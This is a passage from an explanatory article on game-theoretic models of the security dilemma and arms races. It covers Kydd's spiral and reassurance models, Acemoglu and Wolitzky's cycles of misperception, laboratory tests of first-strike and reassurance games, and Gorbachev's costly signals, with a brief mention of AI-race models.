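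More weapons make war worse for attacker and victim alike, so they reduce the temptation to attack but may increase the fear of waiting. Suppose V is 10:

| Weapons | F | W | S | Sum of the two brackets | Peace possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 5 | 4 | −1 | yes |
| Moderately destructive | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Extremely destructive | −20 | −25 | −28 | −27 | yes |

If both groups knew all the payoffs, peace would be possible in every row. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this pattern could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by attacking first. But the weaker side must still have enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

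Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, reach a different result about very damaging wars. In their game, each side can seize part of a disputed territory and leave the other to give way or fight. If war would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, each side's fear of a seizure makes it more likely to seize territory itself, which increases the other's fear. If war would be very damaging, the game resembles chicken, and a further increase in the damage can encourage seizures because each side expects the other to give way. They note that surprise attacks that lead straight to war might be an exception, because fear could then build in the same way if war would be very damaging and moving first brings a large advantage.

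### Laboratory tests

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the 2004 model with 160 people at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, for money, against an anonymous partner, and chose between options labelled X (arm) and Y (hold back). The loss d was 11 and the gain μ was 5. Each player's cost of arming had a 10% chance of being 3, which made arming the better choice whatever the partner did, and a 40% chance of being 5.1. Otherwise the player was a normal type, with a cost of 9 in half of the sessions and 8 in the others. In some sessions, partners could exchange free-form messages before choosing.

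| Normal players' cost | Armed without talk | Armed with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (multiplier condition fails) | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 (multiplier condition holds) | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The multiplier condition made no statistically significant difference, but this was a weak test. A normal player with a cost of 8 who expected other normal players to hold back would have been indifferent between arming and holding back, so the theory did not clearly predict that everyone would arm.

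Talk had a very large effect. A group of 40 would normally include about four aggressors, so almost everyone who could be persuaded to hold back seems to have done so. But the experiment did not test the "Hawk" and "Dove" equilibrium itself, because players could write what they liked.

Other experiments on Aumann's objection have had mixed results. According to Khan's review, Charness (2000) found that talk helped players coordinate when they announced their intentions before choosing, but that they behaved differently when they chose before announcing. Clark and colleagues (2001) found that agreements were fragile when players wanted their partner to cooperate regardless of their own choice. Khan also tested provocation by a third party and found no significant increase in aggression.

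Other experiments gave neither side a material incentive to attack. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) found that a significant proportion of participants still attacked a potential threat. An attack in this game costs the attacker a little and the victim more. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a study of 176 people who played the same game, which found that fear led people to attack but spite did not.

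In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) study a first-strike game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses all past earnings and most future ones, and can no longer strike back. The attacker gains nothing except safety, yet up to 80% of participants attacked. Comparing four versions of the game, they found no sign that players attacked out of pure nastiness, but a strong fear that others would. The multiplier model starts from a small number of real aggressors, whereas these players feared aggressors who apparently did not exist. Where mutual trust developed, it greatly reduced the attacks.

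In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to this game. In each of 12 rounds, players could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar. A player with more rockets could destroy the other safely, but an attack between equally armed players destroyed both. Attacks were much rarer when players could not see each other's arsenals, although players did not buy significantly fewer rockets. Giving one player a head start of half a rocket made attacks much more common. This does not contradict Chassang and Padro i Miquel's claim that inequality can promote peace, because their claim requires the weaker side to be able to harm an attacker, and in this game the stronger player could attack without fear of retaliation.

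Talk may also reduce preventive war. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested bargaining between a declining power and a rising one, whose chance of winning a war increased between two rounds. Preventive wars were less common when the two powers could communicate.

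## Kydd's model of trust, spirals and reassurance

In most of the models described so far, each side brings a fixed level of trust to a crisis, and only talk can change it. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model, each player watches what the other does, revises its trust and then acts again. An arms build-up or a concession therefore matters for its effect on trust as well as its military effect.

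### Why a build-up can raise fear without bias

When one state builds up its forces, others sometimes conclude that it is more aggressive than they had thought. Scholars have often blamed psychological bias for this. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) showed that it can also happen between states that reason correctly.

Each state in Kydd's model starts with private, imperfect intelligence about the other, which leaves some security seekers trusting and others fearful. A state knows neither the other's aims nor how much the other fears it. In the first round, each state decides whether to build arms and whether to attack. In the second, it decides only whether to attack. Kydd assumes a first-strike advantage because without one there would be no danger of war between security seekers.

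In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers do not build, while fearful ones build just as aggressors do. A build-up is a sign of either fear or greed, and the other state cannot tell which. Suppose a state has 70% trust in its rival and half of all security seekers are fearful. Out of every 100 possible rivals, 30 aggressors and 35 fearful security seekers would build, so a build-up reduces trust from 70% to 35/65, or 54%. If the trust threshold is 60%, a rival that armed only out of fear has given a security seeker a reason to attack it.

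This result requires both trusting and fearful states, because a build-up would reveal nothing if every security seeker built, and only aggressors would cause alarm if none did.

A security seeker can also stop the spiral by not building. Kydd finds this most likely for weak states and for those with high costs of arms racing and war. Words are less convincing than restraint. In a 1907 interview, the German kaiser claimed his navy was meant for use against Japan, but this claim only made relations with Britain worse.

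### How many conflicts are tragic

Kydd calls a spiral between two security seekers tragic. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, he argues that such spirals are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. Two security seekers fight only if at least one of them makes a mistake, whereas an aggressor can fight without one.

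Suppose that 80% of states are security seekers, that intelligence about a rival's type is wrong 5% of the time, and that the trust threshold is 50%. Security seekers then attack only when their intelligence points to an aggressor. Two security seekers come into conflict a little under 10% of the time. Pairs with at least one aggressor make up 36% of all pairs and always come into conflict. About 15% of conflicts are therefore tragic. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the tragic share falls to about 0.4%.

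Kydd applied this reasoning to the origins of the Cold War. Revisionist historians had described two security-seeking powers caught in a spiral. He sided with the traditional account, in which the United States wanted security and was fairly trusting at first, while the Soviet Union was probably expansionist. The historical record can only weakly support the model, because almost any course of events fits one of its many equilibria.

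### Misperceptions that the other side cannot see

Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept Kydd's claim for a single encounter but not for rivals that meet repeatedly. They begin with a version of the stag hunt in which one state moves first and the other responds. The second state always recognises an attack, but with probability π it mistakes restraint for an attack.

Moving in turn makes restraint easier to sustain than moving simultaneously if

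π < g / (1 + l)

When g and l are both 0.5, the limit is 33%. If π is 5%, the first mover needs about 35% trust to hold back, compared with 50% when both states move at once. Above that 35% level, war is no longer an equilibrium, because a security seeker that moves first can show its restraint. When l is 4, the limit is only 10%. The result also assumes that an attack never takes the second state by surprise, so it fits an open mobilisation better than a sudden strike.

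Acemoglu and Wolitzky then repeat the game, with the two states taking turns to move first. If both sides can see every misperception, two security seekers whose initial trust is high enough eventually settle into peace. When a state knows that its rival has misread it, it understands why the rival is hostile and keeps holding back until the rival sees its restraint correctly.

The outcome can be very different if only the observer knows what it thought it saw. Take two security seekers, A and B, with 80% trust in each other, the same payoffs and a 5% rate of misperception:

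1. A holds back, but B thinks A has attacked. B's trust in A falls to 17%.
2. B moves first in the next period and attacks. A allows for the chance that a misperception caused this, but its trust in B still falls to 28%.
3. Both are now below the 35% that a first mover needs, so A attacks too. From then on, each would attack whether it was a security seeker or an aggressor, so neither learns anything that could restore its trust.

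This trap requires three conditions. Initial trust must be high enough for the first mover to hold back, π must be below g / (1 + l), and A's trust after the second step must be too low for A to hold back again. The last condition can fail if misperceptions are common, because an apparent attack is then weaker evidence of aggression. If the misperception rate were 10%, A's trust would fall only to 43%, above its threshold of 37%, so A would hold back again and B might see this correctly.

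If each side remembers only the other's latest move, conflict comes in cycles. After long enough, a state realises that an old misperception could easily have started the conflict, and it tries restraint again. When misperceptions are rarer, an apparent attack damages trust more, so states wait longer before trying restraint. In the example, cutting the misperception rate from 5% to 0.1% lengthens the interval between these fresh starts from 3 periods to 134. Tragic conflict accounts for about 15% of conflict periods at the higher rate and about 10% at the lower one. In the single encounter above, the same improvement in information almost eliminated tragic conflict.

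Acemoglu and Wolitzky see such a cycle in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives alternated between civil war and peace from 1851 until they agreed to share power in 1957. They conclude that mediators need to reduce mistrust as well as misperception, because if misperceptions became rarer but mistrust remained, conflicts would be fewer but longer.

But their players care only about the present encounter, so neither A nor B would risk restraint now to win back trust for later. Real governments sometimes take that risk, and Kydd examines when it is worth taking in his other main model.

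### The reassurance game

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) set out the conditions under which states can reassure each other through costly signals. He developed the argument in his 2005 book. In the model, two states play two rounds, and in each round they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. The first round's payoffs are α times those of the second, so if α is 0.2, the first round matters one-fifth as much.

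Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the game with these second-round payoffs:

| Outcome for the player | Security seeker | Aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Defects alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates alone | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but only an aggressor prefers exploiting a rival to cooperating with it. A security seeker is therefore more willing to risk cooperation. With these payoffs, the trust threshold for a single round is 50%.

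A second round can make cooperation worthwhile at lower levels of trust. Suppose security seekers cooperate in the first round and aggressors defect, so each side's first move reveals its type. Two security seekers then cooperate again in the second round, and in any other pairing both sides defect. This is an equilibrium only if neither type gains by imitating the other.

A security seeker expects:

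- from cooperating first, t × (2α + 2) − (1 − t) × α
- from defecting first, t × α

It therefore cooperates if α is no greater than 2t / (1 − 2t). When trust is 50% or more, it cooperates however large α is.

An aggressor expects:

- from defecting first, t × 2α
- from cooperating first and defecting later, t × (α + 2) − (1 − t) × α

It defects in the first round if α is at least 2t. If α is smaller, it does better by cooperating in the first round and exploiting its rival in the second, where the stakes are higher.

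| Trust | Smallest α that works | Largest α that works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

At 33% trust and an α of 1, a security seeker expects 0.67 from cooperating and 0.33 from defecting, while an aggressor expects 0.33 from cooperating and 0.67 from defecting. If α is 0.4, an aggressor expects 0.53 from imitating a security seeker and only 0.27 from defecting, so cooperation doesn't distinguish security seekers from aggressors. If α is 3, a security seeker expects 1 from defecting and 0.67 from cooperating, so neither type cooperates.

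Reassurance can work at any level of trust above zero if α has the right value. Kydd concluded that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range of suitable values becomes very narrow as trust falls, and governments cannot always choose the stakes. If α can only be 1, reassurance fails whenever trust is below 25%. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, argue that the right conditions rarely exist.

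As in the single-round game, mutual defection is always an equilibrium too, but Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for states with enough trust.

Kydd's "costly signal" is also closer to a risk than a certain loss, since a security seeker that meets another one loses nothing by cooperating. The game assumes that a state exploited in the first round is no weaker in the second, so the risk must be one that a state can survive. A partial troop withdrawal might fit this assumption, but leaving a border undefended against a possible surprise attack would not.

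### Gorbachev's concessions and reforms

Kydd used the reassurance game to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded the West that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist. Kydd treats the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as the first important costly signal. Larger steps followed, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts that Gorbachev announced at the United Nations in 1988, and his decision to let Eastern European countries choose their own political course. An expansionist leader would have been unwilling to give up so much, so each step was evidence that Soviet aims had changed.

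The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that this process began earlier, inside the Soviet Union. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* argues that domestic policies can reveal a state's intentions without exposing it to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. Gorbachev freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, a year before the missile treaty. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. McManus and her co-authors argue that the wider political and economic reforms that followed made the treaty easier to reach.

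Their model adds a measure of the share of a state's payoff from its first move that does not depend on what its rival does. For example, a government gets most of the benefit of freeing dissidents or reforming its economy even if its rival is hostile. If this independent share is greater than l / (l + 1 − g), a security seeker will take the first step however little it trusts its rival. The formula is the same as the trust threshold, with the independent share in place of trust. With their illustrative payoffs, the share must exceed 45%. Above that level there is also no upper limit on how important the first step can be, which would explain why Gorbachev could begin with sweeping reforms.

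A state's domestic policy is evidence of its foreign policy aims only if the two are correlated, and the correlation is often weak. How the policy is interpreted also depends on the observer. During the Cold War, for example, American officials were reassured when right-wing dictators repressed communists. In the Soviet case, domestic reform and arms talks overlapped for years, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to Western trust.

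### Testing reassurance in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game with 321 participants at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The computer paired players at random. Each player knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was a security seeker, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The value of α ranged from 0.2 to 2. Between rounds, players earned extra money for guessing their partner's type correctly.

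The results supported the mechanism. Security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2, but nearly 85% when it was 2. Cooperation was therefore better evidence that a player was a security seeker when the stakes were higher, and players' trust rose more after they saw it. High stakes also made security seekers less willing to cooperate. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts.

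But cooperation was much rarer than predicted. Across all levels of trust, the highest rate of second-round cooperation between security seekers was just over 40%, at an α of 0.6. With trust at two-thirds, the highest rate was 54%. With trust at one-third, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time when α was between 0.4 and 1. The model predicts some failure at 0.4 and 0.6, where aggressors sometimes imitate security seekers, but none at 0.8 and 1.

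Some players seem to have been too pessimistic. Security seekers defected in the first round in 43% of the cases where cooperating would have paid better, given how others actually behaved. With trust at two-thirds and α at 0.6, cooperating was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. The defectors also learned less from a partner's cooperation and guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

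Even a minority of pessimists makes reassurance harder for everyone else. If only 60% of security seekers take the first step, a player with 33% trust has a 20% chance of meeting a player who cooperates. The range of α in which reassurance works then falls from 0.67–2.00 to 0.40–0.67. This may help explain why cooperation peaked at lower stakes than expected in Yoder and Haynes's preliminary low-trust trials.

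Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may describe how some people behave. Many of their players risked cooperating, so worst-case thinking seems to be a trait of some individuals rather than something the situation forces on everyone. Political leaders may also reason better than students or have more experience of such problems. Low trust is also consistent with Kydd's model, which implies that the workable range shrinks as trust falls.

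### Two types and two actions

Some writers use the stag hunt without allowing for aggressors. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats a race to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) as a stag hunt between informed security seekers, and proposes verification to prevent it. This assumption puts trust at almost 100%, but a government that doubts its rival's motives and expects the winner to gain a decisive military advantage would have a high trust threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that racing is the only stable outcome when the rivals are almost level and see little harm in losing control of the technology.

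Kydd's model also relies on simplifying assumptions of the kind Fearon criticised in *Two States, Two Types, Two Actions* (2011), which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call a constructive critique. If all security seekers have the same payoffs and beliefs, they share one trust threshold, so fear cannot spread from the less reluctant to the more reluctant as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model. With only two actions, a state can accept or refuse a risk but cannot adjust its size, although successful reassurance depends on choosing the right size.

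Fearon's later *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* lets states choose how much to arm as well as whether to attack. Arms also give a state more influence over disputed issues. States can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but the danger of war restricts how far they can do so. Reassurance about motives would not remove the costs of competition, because those costs do not come from uncertainty about whether a rival wants more territory.
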